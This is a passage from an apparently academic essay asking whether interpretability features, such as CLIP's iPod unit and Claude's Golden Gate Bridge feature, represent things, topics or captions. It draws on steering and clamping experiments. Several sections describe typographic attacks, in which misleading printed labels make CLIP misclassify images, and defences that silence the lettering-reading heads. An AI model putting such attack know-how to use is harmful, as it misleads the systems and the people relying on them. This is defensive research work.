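| The pixels form one of the patterns that activate the unit | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

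On the first account, three of the four firings are mistakes. If we relaxed the content to *the picture shows an iPod*, the drawing would be correct, but the word and the apple would still be mistakes. A defender could also treat the unit as something like a name, as we considered for the bridge feature. We would then have to look for errors in how CLIP uses the unit to match pictures to captions.

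The topic account handles the first three inputs well, but the apple is less clear. The table lists the firing as a mistake because the picture is mainly about an apple. But the joke depends on the iPod's maker being called Apple, so someone could fairly say that the picture is about both.

If the unit represents what a caption would probably mention, all four firings are correct. Someone who posted the picture of the apple would very probably mention the iPod, since the label is the reason for taking the picture. The pixel account also makes all four correct, but only because it counts every pattern that activates the unit, so no firing could be a mistake. On the caption account, firing on a street scene because of a tiny iPod poster in the background would be a mistake, since hardly anyone would mention the poster. The caption account also explains why these patterns belong together, which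 a list of patterns does not.

The likely caption is textual content, even though the unit's inputs are all pictures. This content concerns what a person wrote, or would write, to go with the picture. It differs from the words a language model is about to write, because CLIP's image encoder doesn't write anything.

The way CLIP uses its units also supports this account. If we ignore the layout of the picture and some rescaling, the score for a picture and a caption is roughly

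score ≈ Σₖ xₖ · wₖ(caption)

where xₖ is the activation of unit k and wₖ is a weight that depends on the caption. So a unit in this layer has its effect by making some captions fit better and others worse. Goh and colleagues checked this for units that help to represent emotions. They fed in a blank image, artificially raised the activation of a unit, and confirmed that the score for the corresponding emotion word went up. They also looked at an earlier version of the network that OpenAI had trained to predict captions word by word, and its features seemed much the same. The two training methods differ a good deal, but both reward a network for finding out what people write about pictures.

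A finding by Materzyńska and colleagues also fits this account. When they used CLIP to guide an image generator, prompts made of random letters were more likely than real words to produce pictures of lettering. They suggest this is because the random strings have no visual meaning. A picture captioned "vfnpcd" would most likely show those letters.

Misclassifying the apple also looks like less of a blunder on this account. The classifier's answer is wrong, because the user asked for the object and got the text on its label. But the classifier has to choose one answer from a fixed list, so its choice of "iPod" doesn't show that CLIP failed to register the apple. Users have found that captions that give more context than a bare class name remove many of these errors.

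### Captions and the things they describe

An obvious reply is that the caption account may only redescribe a unit that represents iPods. People write "iPod" under a photograph mostly because there is an iPod in it, so it would be mysterious if a unit predicted captions without tracking iPods at all.

This reply is stronger for CLIP than for a model trained only on text. In an ordinary photograph of an iPod, the iPod causes the pixels by reflecting light into the camera. It separately causes the caption, because the photographer saw it and wrote about it. CLIP is trained to find what a picture shares with its caption but not with thousands of other captions, and for many photographs that is the object itself. A text-only model isn't trained to match descriptions with photographs of what they describe.

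But a picture and its caption can have something in common other than the object in front of the camera. A caption may repeat the words on a poster, or name the occasion for a photograph, as when people post a picture of a cake with the words "Happy birthday, Mum". Goh and colleagues found units for emotions, holidays, art styles and periods of history, most of which aren't physical objects. Whether a person gets a unit of their own also seems to depend partly on how often they appear in the data and how strongly others feel about them. Captions clearly influence what CLIP learns to distinguish, but this can't settle what its features represent, because people too mostly learn to recognise the things that others talk about.

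We can compare the two accounts with Shea's test, which is to find the correlation that would help the system most if it were stronger. Suppose somebody posts a photograph of a desk with an iPod on it under the caption "My new flat". A unit that tracked iPods more reliably would fire, making the right caption harder to find. If somebody instead photographs an unopened parcel and writes "My iPod has arrived", a unit that tracked captions more reliably would fire, which would help CLIP find the caption. If CLIP's task is to match pictures with captions, the test favours the account on which the unit tracks captions.

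Shea's treatment of networks suggests how the worldly account could still hold for CLIP. The middle units of the box-sorting network identify objects as a step towards choosing a box. CLIP could likewise identify what is in a picture first, then use that to work out a likely caption. The earlier stage could then represent things even if units like 244 do not. Experiments can test whether CLIP has such a stage, separate from its ability to read.

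### Separating reading from recognition

Materzyńska and colleagues first tested how closely CLIP's image encoder connects printed words with the things they name. They gave it photographs of scenes and objects, along with pictures of printed class names, and checked whether it represented each photograph as most similar to the picture of its own name. It did so for 15.6 percent of photographs of places and 10.6 percent of ImageNet photographs, where guessing would give well under 1 percent. The encoder therefore does connect printed words with what they name, but much less reliably than CLIP matches photographs to typed captions.

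They also found that CLIP can read meaningless strings of letters. Given a picture of a random string, it picked out the same string from 20,000 typed ones 62 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for real words. Most of the random strings almost certainly never appeared in the photographs CLIP was trained on.

They then trained two projections, one to keep spelling and the other to remove it. A projection keeps some directions in the encoder's output and discards the rest. The results for matching pictures of real words to typed ones, and for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs, were as follows.

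| Version of CLIP's output | Matching words | Classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| Projection that keeps spelling | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| Projection that removes spelling | 1.4% | 50.4% |

The second projection also helped against typographic attacks. It raised accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 percent on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, even though Materzyńska and colleagues had trained it only on computer-generated lettering.

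Later studies looked for where in the network the two processes happen. Most of them used versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Such an encoder divides the picture into patches and uses many small components, called attention heads, to gather information from them into a separate token. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on this token at every layer, some to identify the object and others to identify a word printed over it. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, just after a few heads that attend strongly to lettering. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99 percent of the time.

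Hufe and colleagues then switched off some of the heads that attend to lettering, never more than about a tenth of all the heads in a model. This raised accuracy on mislabelled ImageNet pictures by up to 22 percent and lowered it by less than 1 percent on normal ones. In a further test, the misleading word had more influence when they increased these heads' attention to the patches and less when they reduced it. So these heads carry the information that causes the mistake, rather than just being active when a picture contains lettering.

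Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to choose the heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, chose them without labelled pictures by sampling random directions in each head's output and measuring how much patches with lettering contributed to those directions. They also silenced the reading heads in the CLIP-style encoders of larger models that answer questions about pictures, and these models then gave more correct answers about pictures with distracting text.

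In November 2026 the same group published a more detailed analysis, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds separate features for each head. Some heads mostly had features for objects, such as mallards or film cameras, and the pictures that activated each feature looked alike. Others mostly had features for lettering. One such feature fired on pictures with nothing in common except words that looked like "Tamron" and "Tabor". Many heads fell between the two groups, and the researchers left those unclassified. Across five versions of CLIP, suppressing the lettering heads raised average accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs from 45.6 to as much as 82.4 percent, and lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about one percentage point.

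These results make it less plausible that a unit like 244 represents a single thing. If one process recognises shapes, another reads letters, and the two combine only late in the network, the unit's responses to photographs and to words may have separate causes. It is natural to describe the combined response as useful for identifying an image's likely caption. None of these studies traced unit 244, and RN50x4 has a different design from the vision transformers. But RN50x4 also has late units that respond to spelling, including one that responds to words ending in "-ing".

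The heads that respond to objects and ignore lettering are therefore the parts of CLIP that we have most reason to label with things in the world. Yet the argument from cross-modal invariance supports this label least for these heads, because a head that responds to mallards but not to the word "mallard" lacks the response to text that made the Spider-Man neuron famous. The case for saying that it represents mallards would have to rest on the variety of photographs and drawings it responds to. That case is closer to Schulte's constancy than to Dretske's two routes, and it faces Balthazar's objection that the pictures may share some nearby visual property.

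The repairs also don't show that these heads represent mallards rather than captions about mallards. In the classification tests, the right answer is the name of a class, so a network that identifies the object also identifies the word people would use for it. To separate the two, researchers would need photographs of things that appear in pictures all the time but that people almost never mention, such as door handles and plug sockets. If a head still picked these out, even though training on captions had never rewarded it for doing so, it would be tracking things in a way that the likely caption can't explain.

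## What the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to

In one respect, Claude 3 Sonnet is a better test of cross-modal invariance than CLIP's image encoder, which receives only pictures. Claude receives the bridge's name as tokens and a photograph of it as pixels, so two quite different kinds of input can activate the bridge feature. But researchers have published far more about the feature's responses to text than to images, and most of its responses are weak and have little connection to the bridge.

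### Strong responses to text

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They examined four features closely, including the one for the bridge. They chose them because their labels were straightforward, and warned that the features were not typical.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked the bridge label against roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations on the autoencoder's training text. Claude 3 Opus scored how well the label fitted the text at each point, from 0 if it was irrelevant to 3 if it cleanly identified the text that activated the feature. A label that fitted only loosely, or fitted something nearby, got 1 or 2. The strong activations all scored highly. This makes it unlikely that the label names the wrong subject, but it doesn't show whether the feature represents the bridge itself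 or something closer to the input, such as text about the bridge.

In one of the passages that activated the feature most strongly, travellers hope to reach the bridge before sunset. In another, the bridge is "across the country", and a third compares some other structure's colour with the bridge's. The feature therefore fires strongly even when the bridge is nowhere near the people in the story. The third passage seems to be about something else and mentions the bridge only in passing, so a topic label has to be fairly loose. All of Templeton and colleagues' printed examples contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", so we can't tell from them whether the feature responds to the string or the topic.

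Templeton and colleagues made that separation more convincingly for two features that respond to computer code. The first fires on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on code that divides by zero, which involves no misspelling. The second fires on the name "bar" when the program defines "bar" as a function that adds, but not when the function multiplies. The response changes while the string stays the same, so the feature can't just represent the string. A comparable test for the bridge feature would use the words "Golden Gate Bridge" to name the bridge, a cocktail and a yoga pose. Even if the feature responded only to the bridge, it could represent the topic of the text rather than the bridge itself. The code features avoid this difficulty because a bug is in the text that the model reads,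 whereas the bridge is not.

### Translations and photographs

Templeton and colleagues also gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They first removed any English in brackets. For every sentence, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

This result counts against a label that names a single string, and it also rules out shared spelling as an explanation. The Greek sentence reproduces the sound of "Golden Gate" in Greek letters, while the Russian one translates the meaning, so the two names have almost nothing in common as strings. However, the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article both names its subject and describes it, here as a suspension bridge over a strait, so the feature could be responding to the name, the description or both. The result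 fits the topic label because all of these sentences are about the bridge. It also fits the worldly label because they refer to the same object, although none of them is a sign that the bridge is present.

The feature also fires on images of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues describe their features as generalising to images "despite text-only training", but this refers to the training of the autoencoder, not of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, all the Claude 3 models accept images as well as text. That document doesn't list images separately in its account of the training data, but a model that can describe photographs has almost certainly learned from pictures accompanied by text. The feature's response to a photograph therefore doesn't show that a model trained only on text can represent the bridge itself.

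Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text, so it can't have created the connection between photographs of the bridge and text about it. Had they trained it on both, it might have put the two under one feature merely to save space in its dictionary. Claude itself must respond to photographs of the bridge with activity along a direction that it also uses for text about the bridge, which is good evidence that the invariance belongs to the model. This doesn't explain why Claude learned to connect the two. The reason may be much the same as for CLIP, since people who write about such a photograph usually mention the bridge.

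The evidence about images is also limited. Anthropic's announcement of the research illustrates the feature with one image and text in five languages besides English, and describes it as "sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". That wording fits a feature that labels a topic better than one that represents the bridge itself. Either kind of feature would respond to a photograph of the real bridge, since the bridge is both what the camera recorded and what the picture is about. A holiday portrait in which the bridge is visible but tiny, or a photograph of a replica, would be a more useful test.

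### Weak responses to other things

When the feature fires weakly, the input is often about something else, such as another San Francisco landmark, a similar bridge or a monument in another country. Templeton and colleagues suggested several explanations, which have different consequences for the label.

| Explanation of the weak responses | Consequence for the label |
|---|---|
| The strength of the activation expresses Claude's confidence | The label can stand, and a weak response to Alcatraz is a low estimate, not a mistake |
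| The feature fires strongly for central examples and weakly for related ideas | The content comes in degrees, such as how closely the input relates to the bridge |
| The autoencoder has not separated the features cleanly | The direction is a poor guide to what Claude represents |
| Other features overlap with this one and interfere with it | The label can stand, and the weak responses are mistakes |
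| The label is slightly wrong | The content is something broader, or something else |

The first two explanations suit a topic label, since a passage about Alcatraz is more likely than most to go on to mention the bridge and is on a related subject. They are harder to reconcile with the view that the feature works like a name, because the name "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't refer to Alcatraz even slightly. Interference helps the worldly label most, because it would let us treat the response to Alcatraz as an error.

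The features with the most similar directions also suggest that the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents a subject people write about. Anthropic found that they included features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. The earthquake happened decades before the bridge was built, and a basketball team doesn't resemble a bridge, but people write about all of these things in connection with San Francisco. This doesn't settle what the feature represents, because someone thinking about the actual bridge may also be reminded of *Vertigo*.

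One critic raised the more basic objection that the feature has so many weak activations that the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Claude 3 Opus's scores. If so, "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only a minority of the feature's responses. This is a problem whether the label refers to the bridge itself or to the bridge as a topic, since an irrelevant passage is not about the bridge either.

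Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to mean little and pointed out that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They had also found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder much less accurate. We could therefore apply the label only to activations above some threshold. But if we chose the threshold because the label fits above it, we would be using our view of the content to decide what counts as the vehicle. The threshold would be easier to justify if activations below it had no effect on later layers of Claude. Until researchers show that, the weak activations might still matter in combination with other features.

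### Mentions that the feature may miss

So far we have considered how often the input concerns the bridge when the feature fires. A label also implies something about the reverse case:

specificity = P(input concerns the bridge | feature fires)

sensitivity = P(feature fires | input concerns the bridge)

A feature that fired on only 100 of 1,000 passages about the bridge, and on nothing else, would have perfect specificity but a sensitivity of 10 percent. Templeton and colleagues said they had not found a rigorous way to measure sensitivity on a large scale, partly because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce. They offered the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check. They also warned that many features may represent something more specific than their labels suggest.

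Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the sampling problem by having language models write new passages similar to those on which a feature had fired, then checking whether the feature fired on the new ones too. Many features that seemed easy to interpret often failed to fire, even though people who compared the passages confirmed that the new ones resembled the originals. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries became larger.

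The last result is a reason for caution about the bridge feature, which comes from a very large dictionary. Features often split as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the bridge feature is likewise one of several, it may respond in only some of the contexts where the bridge comes up.

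Knowing which inputs the feature misses would help us choose its label. If it fired on the name in any language but missed "the orange bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay", a label that named an open class of strings would fit better than a topic label. Firing on the description as well would support the topic label. Templeton and colleagues report that many of their features for countries fire on descriptions of the country as well as on its name, so it wouldn't be surprising if this feature did the same.

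Low sensitivity would also weaken the argument from many routes, which depends on very different inputs leading to the same state. But it wouldn't show that Claude fails to represent the bridge, because several features could represent it together. For instance, Claude could list every London borough, although Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them.

### How probable is the bridge?

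Under Lloyd's rule, a state represents the single event that is most probable given that state. To apply this to the bridge feature with invented numbers, suppose the feature fires strongly on 1,000 inputs. We count the bridge as present if it was in front of the writer or the camera when somebody made the input. This is a generous criterion because the bridge is never in front of the computer.

| Input (all numbers invented) | Inputs | English name appears | Input refers to or shows the bridge | Bridge was present |
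|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text that names the bridge | 700 | 700 | 700 | 30 |
| Translations, and descriptions without the name | 190 | 0 | 190 | 10 |
| Photographs of the bridge | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Drawings of the bridge | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Text and pictures of other landmarks | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 990 | 120 |

When the feature responds strongly, the probability is 0.99 that the input refers to or shows the bridge, 0.70 that the English name appears, and 0.12 that the bridge was present. Lloyd's rule therefore favours the topic label.

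This result doesn't depend much on the numbers. If half of the inputs were photographs, the bridge would be present far more often, but every photograph of the bridge also counts as an input that shows it. As long as that holds for all the inputs made at the bridge,

P(bridge was present | strong response) ≤ P(input refers to or shows the bridge | strong response)

The label "the bridge itself" can at best fit the feature's responses as well as the label "mentions and images of the bridge". It would fit better only if the feature fired strongly on many inputs that people made at the bridge but that neither mention nor show it, such as a close-up of a face.

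The rule has two weaknesses that affect the comparison. First, as Aizawa pointed out, it favors nearby causes. Given a strong response, it is certain that the input was one of those that produce strong responses. Lloyd can exclude this answer only by denying that such a mixed collection is a single event. Second, the rule also favors events in the distant past. Given a strong response, it is practically certain that somebody once built the Golden Gate Bridge, and all the mentions and photographs depend on that. But this was just as certain before the feature fired. If we consider only events that the response makes more probable, the rule again selects the topic. For example, if one input in 100,000 concerns the bridge, a strong response raises the probability that the current input does from 0.00001 to 0.99.

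Because the rule compares events, it can count against the view that the feature means *the bridge is here*, but not against the view that the feature works like a name. A name can refer to the bridge on all 990 occasions, whether or not the bridge was present.

### Image input to text-only models

Claude was trained on images, so it is hard to tell how much its features come from text. Models trained only on text are a better test, and researchers have connected several of them to image encoders without changing the language models.

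Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied an especially clear case. They connected GPT-J, a language model that had never processed an image, to BEIT, an image encoder that had been trained without any text. A single linear layer, trained on pictures with captions, turned BEIT's output into input for GPT-J. The researchers compared this arrangement to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch.

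GPT-J, not the linear layer, did most of the translating from pictures into words, mainly between layers 5 and 10 of its 28. When Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the tokens closest to the linear layer's output, these matched the picture no better than the tokens closest to random vectors did. Some of GPT-J's neurons responded to particular kinds of picture and made related words more likely. One in layer 14 responded to horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Switching off the 6,400 neurons that contributed most to a word in the caption, about 1.4 percent of the model's neurons of this kind, reduced the word's probability by 80 percent on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

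These neurons count against a label that names only the strings a model has read, because GPT-J was responding to vectors that matched no particular words. A label that names the words the model is about to produce fits them much better. Schwettmann and colleagues chose the neurons by their contribution to a word in the caption, though only about half of those with the highest scores promoted recognisable English words. A simple linear layer was enough to connect pictures to GPT-J, so the model must already have organised its activations in a way that pictures could fit. But that layer had learned from captioned pictures, so the result doesn't show that text alone connected the neurons to horses.

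Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) report the closest parallel to the bridge feature in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP to a small version of Gemma 2, again through one linear layer, and examined the combined model with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on text. The autoencoders reconstructed the image activations poorly in the early layers. At around layer 18 of 26, they became much more accurate, and the labels of the most active features began to match what was in the picture. So a model trained only on text can also have features that respond to both text and images, though here the images were first processed by CLIP, which had learned from captions.

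Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late convergence in Gemma but not in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. When they trained the linear layer to produce activations that the text autoencoders could describe, feature labels matched the picture roughly three times as often. Because they trained for this match, it is weaker evidence about what the features already represented.

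Kravets and colleagues also checked where in a picture the features fired, which bears on whether they represent a topic or a thing. With DINOv2, an encoder that learned from pictures alone, the image patch that most strongly activated a feature for some object was in the correct part of the picture 93 percent of the time, compared with only 20 percent for CLIP. In one example, a feature for cats fired on a patch that didn't contain the cat. That is a mistake if the feature represents *there is a cat in this patch*, but not if it represents *this picture is about a cat*.

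The language model and its text features were the same in both cases, but the features behaved like labels for a whole picture with one encoder and like labels for objects in particular places with the other. This suggests that learning from text had not determined which of the two they represent.

### Agreement between text and vision models

All of these experiments connected the two models with a trained layer. Other researchers have asked whether text and vision models come to organise things similarly without being connected. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, they increasingly do, because both are learning about the same reality. If so, a text model's features might reflect the world as well as patterns of writing.

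The original evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, researchers found the ten most similar captions according to a language model and the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, about 1.4 of the ten matched on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. With 15 million, fewer than 0.1 matched, whereas comparing two vision models or two language models still gave between 3.5 and 6.2 matches.

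A small collection contains few close neighbours, so the closest match in both models is only roughly similar to the original item. In a collection of millions, the vision model's closest match for a picture of a car may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods in step with the collection, the agreement between the models stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine distinctions, and richer captions did not close the gap.

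In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about one part of the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues had found that agreement with vision models levels off in recent language models. Herbst and colleagues found that it still increases with capability if the captions are clean and informative enough. But they too found much less agreement between text and vision models than between models of the same kind.

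A label as specific as "Golden Gate Bridge" depends on fine distinctions between bridges. Two models could both group bridges together and separate them from horses, but differ in which bridges they represent as most alike. General findings about convergence between models therefore support a label such as "bridge" better than they support the name of one bridge.

Researchers also dispute what causes the agreement that remains. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements, which suggests that they have learned something about what the pictures and words depict. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with one another and attributes their similarity to shared design and shared patterns in the training text. Part of its evidence is that untrained models with random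 weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of similarity. This is a good reason to distrust high scores by themselves, but it doesn't show that trained models resemble each other for the same reason as untrained ones. Shared design also doesn't explain well why models that process different kinds of input agree.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether the agreement has any practical effect. For each word, they found the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the classes of 19 image classifiers that had never received text. They used several hundred class names to fit a rotation that aligned the two sets of directions, then tested it on classes they had left out. Adding the rotated direction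 for a word to an image's activations raised the odds of the matching class about twentyfold relative to the others. With shuffled pairs, there was almost no effect.

The transfer was partial. The rotated directions had 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own directions, and about two-thirds of that effect also went to closely related classes. The right class ranked above all its close relatives in 47 percent of tests, compared with 29 percent by chance. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that the models mostly share broad categories.

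The classifiers were trained without text, but people had chosen their thousand categories, using ones they had words for, and sorted the training pictures into them. DINOv2, which learned without such categories, showed no comparable agreement on this measure, though its ordinary activations did agree with those of language models. The shared structure may therefore come partly from how people divide up the world and not just from the world itself.

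Even perfect agreement between a text model and a vision model would not show whether the text model represents things or topics. Dogs are more like wolves than like lorries, and writing about them follows the same pattern. The text model could match the vision model's arrangement of animals by representing either the animals or the topics people write about, because the relations between the topics largely follow the relations between the animals.

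## What clamping a feature adds

Photographs and translations show what makes the bridge feature fire. In clamping, researchers set the feature's value themselves to test how it affects the output. The effects can be striking. Whether they support the claim that the feature represents the bridge itself depends on what effects we would expect if it did, and what we would expect if it represented something else.

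### Replacing one value

A sparse autoencoder, as we saw, rewrites an activation x as a sum of features, each with a value fᵢ(x) and a direction dᵢ. To clamp feature i at a value c, Templeton and colleagues replaced fᵢ(x) with c. They kept all the other features as they were, along with the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. The new activation is therefore

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))·dᵢ

and the later layers run on x′ instead of x. They did this at every token. They expressed c as a multiple of the highest value that the feature reached on the autoencoder's training text. If that maximum were 4, and the feature were silent on the current token, clamping it at 10 times its maximum would add 40·dᵢ to the activation. Setting c to zero switches the feature off. A negative c pushes the activation the opposite way, to a value the feature never takes by itself.

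The formula contains only one of the two directions that Liu and Deng distinguish, the one that the autoencoder adds back, so clamping bypasses whatever normally makes the feature fire. The results are therefore a fairly independent check on a feature's label. Templeton and colleagues labelled their features by the text that activates them, and then clamped them on prompts where the features were inactive.

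### Three predictions

We need an assumption to predict the effect of clamping a feature from its content. A natural one is that clamping a feature on makes the model behave roughly as if it had picked up that content from its input. Under this assumption, the candidates for the feature's content predict different effects.

If the bridge feature represents tokens, clamping it should produce more bridge-related words. If it represents strings the model has just read, the model should continue as if it had just read "Golden Gate Bridge". If it represents words the model is about to write, the model should write that name or words that usually appear near it.

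If the feature's content is a topic, clamping the feature should make the model write coherent passages about the bridge more often, and these may describe the bridge without naming it.

If the content is the bridge itself, the model should draw inferences consistent with facts about the bridge. For instance, when asked how to leave San Francisco, it should favour destinations to the north, even if its reply never mentions a bridge.

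The predictions overlap, since a sound inference about the bridge is usually also talk about the bridge, and such talk usually contains bridge-related words. So a result supports a more distant content, such as the bridge itself, only if we would not have expected it from the nearer ones, such as the words.

### The bridge and the toll

Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge when the feature was set to 10 times its maximum. With a feature for transit infrastructure at 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Anthropic then put a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up online for 24 hours, under the name Golden Gate Claude. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story.

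The programmer Willison recorded some odder replies in *Golden Gate Claude*. The first name the model suggested for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included an instruction to wipe away any fog and a promise that pedestrians could still walk along the bridge afterwards.

All of this is more than a list of bridge words, so the topic prediction does better than the token-level one. The worldly prediction also has some support, since the bridge does have a toll, orange paint, suspension cables, fog and a path for pedestrians. But the model applied these facts to the things it was describing, a pelican and a tray of pretzels. People also commonly mention most of these facts when writing about the bridge, so we would expect them even if the feature were only a topic label.

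The most famous reply, in which Claude says it is the bridge, fits a topic label better than the worldly label. If the feature meant *the bridge is here*, clamping it should make Claude write as though it were near or on the bridge, not as though it were the bridge. If the feature instead marks the bridge as the topic of the conversation, then "you" in the user's question "What do you look like?" presumably refers to the bridge. Someone who thinks the feature works like a name can say that clamping forces the name onto whatever the conversation is about, whether that is Claude or a pelican. That is reasonable, but it makes almost the same predictions as the topic label.

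The worldly prediction is also hard to test by looking for mistakes. Suppose most websites gave the wrong toll and Golden Gate Claude repeated it. Its answer would follow what people write, as in the Warsaw example, but a person who had read the same websites would make the same mistake about the bridge. So accuracy alone can't separate the topic label from the worldly one. A better test would be whether the model reaches a conclusion that follows from several facts about the bridge but that people rarely write down.

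### Computer code

The clearest inferences in these experiments concern code. One feature fires on many kinds of programming error. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a correct Python program that adds 1 and 2, and clamped this feature at 3 times its maximum. Claude wrote an error report in which it claimed that Python cannot add two integers. Python can, so Claude was reporting an error that did not exist.

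With the feature clamped to minus 5 times its maximum, Claude was given a program containing the misspelled variable "rihgt", which would normally stop it from running. Claude gave the answer 3, as though the variable were spelled correctly. When the prompt ended with the sign that Python is ready for another line, Claude rewrote the program with the spelling corrected, although Templeton and colleagues warn that this depended on the details of the prompt.

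They also clamped the feature for functions that add. The prompt defined a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. Claude normally answers 2. With the addition feature clamped at 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The answer 3 follows from adding 1 and 2, and isn't a word associated with addition in general. With only one pair of numbers, we can't rule out that clamping the feature just happens to favor "3", but testing a few other pairs would settle that.

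If the bridge feature had effects this precise, they would be good evidence against a token-level label. But in the code example, the function is in the prompt itself, like the bugs we considered earlier, and a correct inference about it is also a correct inference about the text. So the addition feature can take part in reasoning without representing anything outside the text.

| Feature and setting | Result | Most distant prediction that it supports |
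|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 10 times maximum | Claude describes itself as the bridge | Bridge talk |
| Bridge, public demonstration | Claude suggests paying the toll | Bridge talk, with a weak case for inference from facts |
| Transit infrastructure, 5 times | Claude mentions a bridge | Related words, perhaps related talk |
| Code error, 3 times | Claude reports an impossible error | Talk about errors |
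| Code error, minus 5 times | Claude gives the output of the corrected program | Inference from facts, but facts about text |
| Addition, 5 times | Claude gives 3 for 1 and 2 | Inference from facts, but facts about text |

### From Texas to California

A later experiment found a similar kind of inference about something outside the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a replacement for parts of the model from about 30 million features, traced which features influenced which, and tested the result by changing features in the original model. They settled on labels for the features before measuring the effects.

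The tracing suggested that the model worked in two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features the researchers labelled "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave a completion that wasn't a capital.

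They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

If the California features represented only that the word "California" was coming, we would expect the model to write it. Instead, the model named a different place, which has the relation to California that the question asked about. The features therefore supply one input to an inference, and other features determine how the model uses it. This is better evidence than Golden Gate Claude because the rest of the reasoning stayed intact.

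The swap shows that the model can answer "Sacramento" without having read the word "California" or being about to write it. It still doesn't show whether the features represent the state or only the topic. Text that is about California and about to name a capital usually continues with "Sacramento", so a model that tracked only topics and their usual continuations could give the same answer. To tell whether the answer depends on California itself or on how people write about California, we would need to know why the features have these connections.

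Two of the team's other experiments also help separate words from their meanings. In one, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for small size with features for heat taken from an English prompt, and the model gave an opposite of "hot" in each language. In the other, the model wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, it often activates features for a word that could end that line, such as "rabbit". When the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, the new line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

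A label that names upcoming words fits these planning features well. They had an effect only at the line break, where the model was choosing its rhyme, and they shaped the words leading up to the ending. But one line that the researchers list as a success of the "rabbit" injection ends with "a timid hare". If that wasn't chance, the plan included the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

The Texas result partly replicates in other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories found the Texas step in the small model Gemma 2, alongside shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku has such shortcuts too. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a method for automatically labelling groups of features, reports a test of Llama 3.1 on the same question. Many groups hardly affected the answer, including several labelled as relating to other states and their capitals.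 Steering a group labelled "western state capitals" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5 percent, whereas steering one labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4 percent.

### Features that detect and features that produce

These weak effects fit the earlier finding that a feature's triggers can be a poor guide to its effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often this happens in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They gave two scores to each of 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models.

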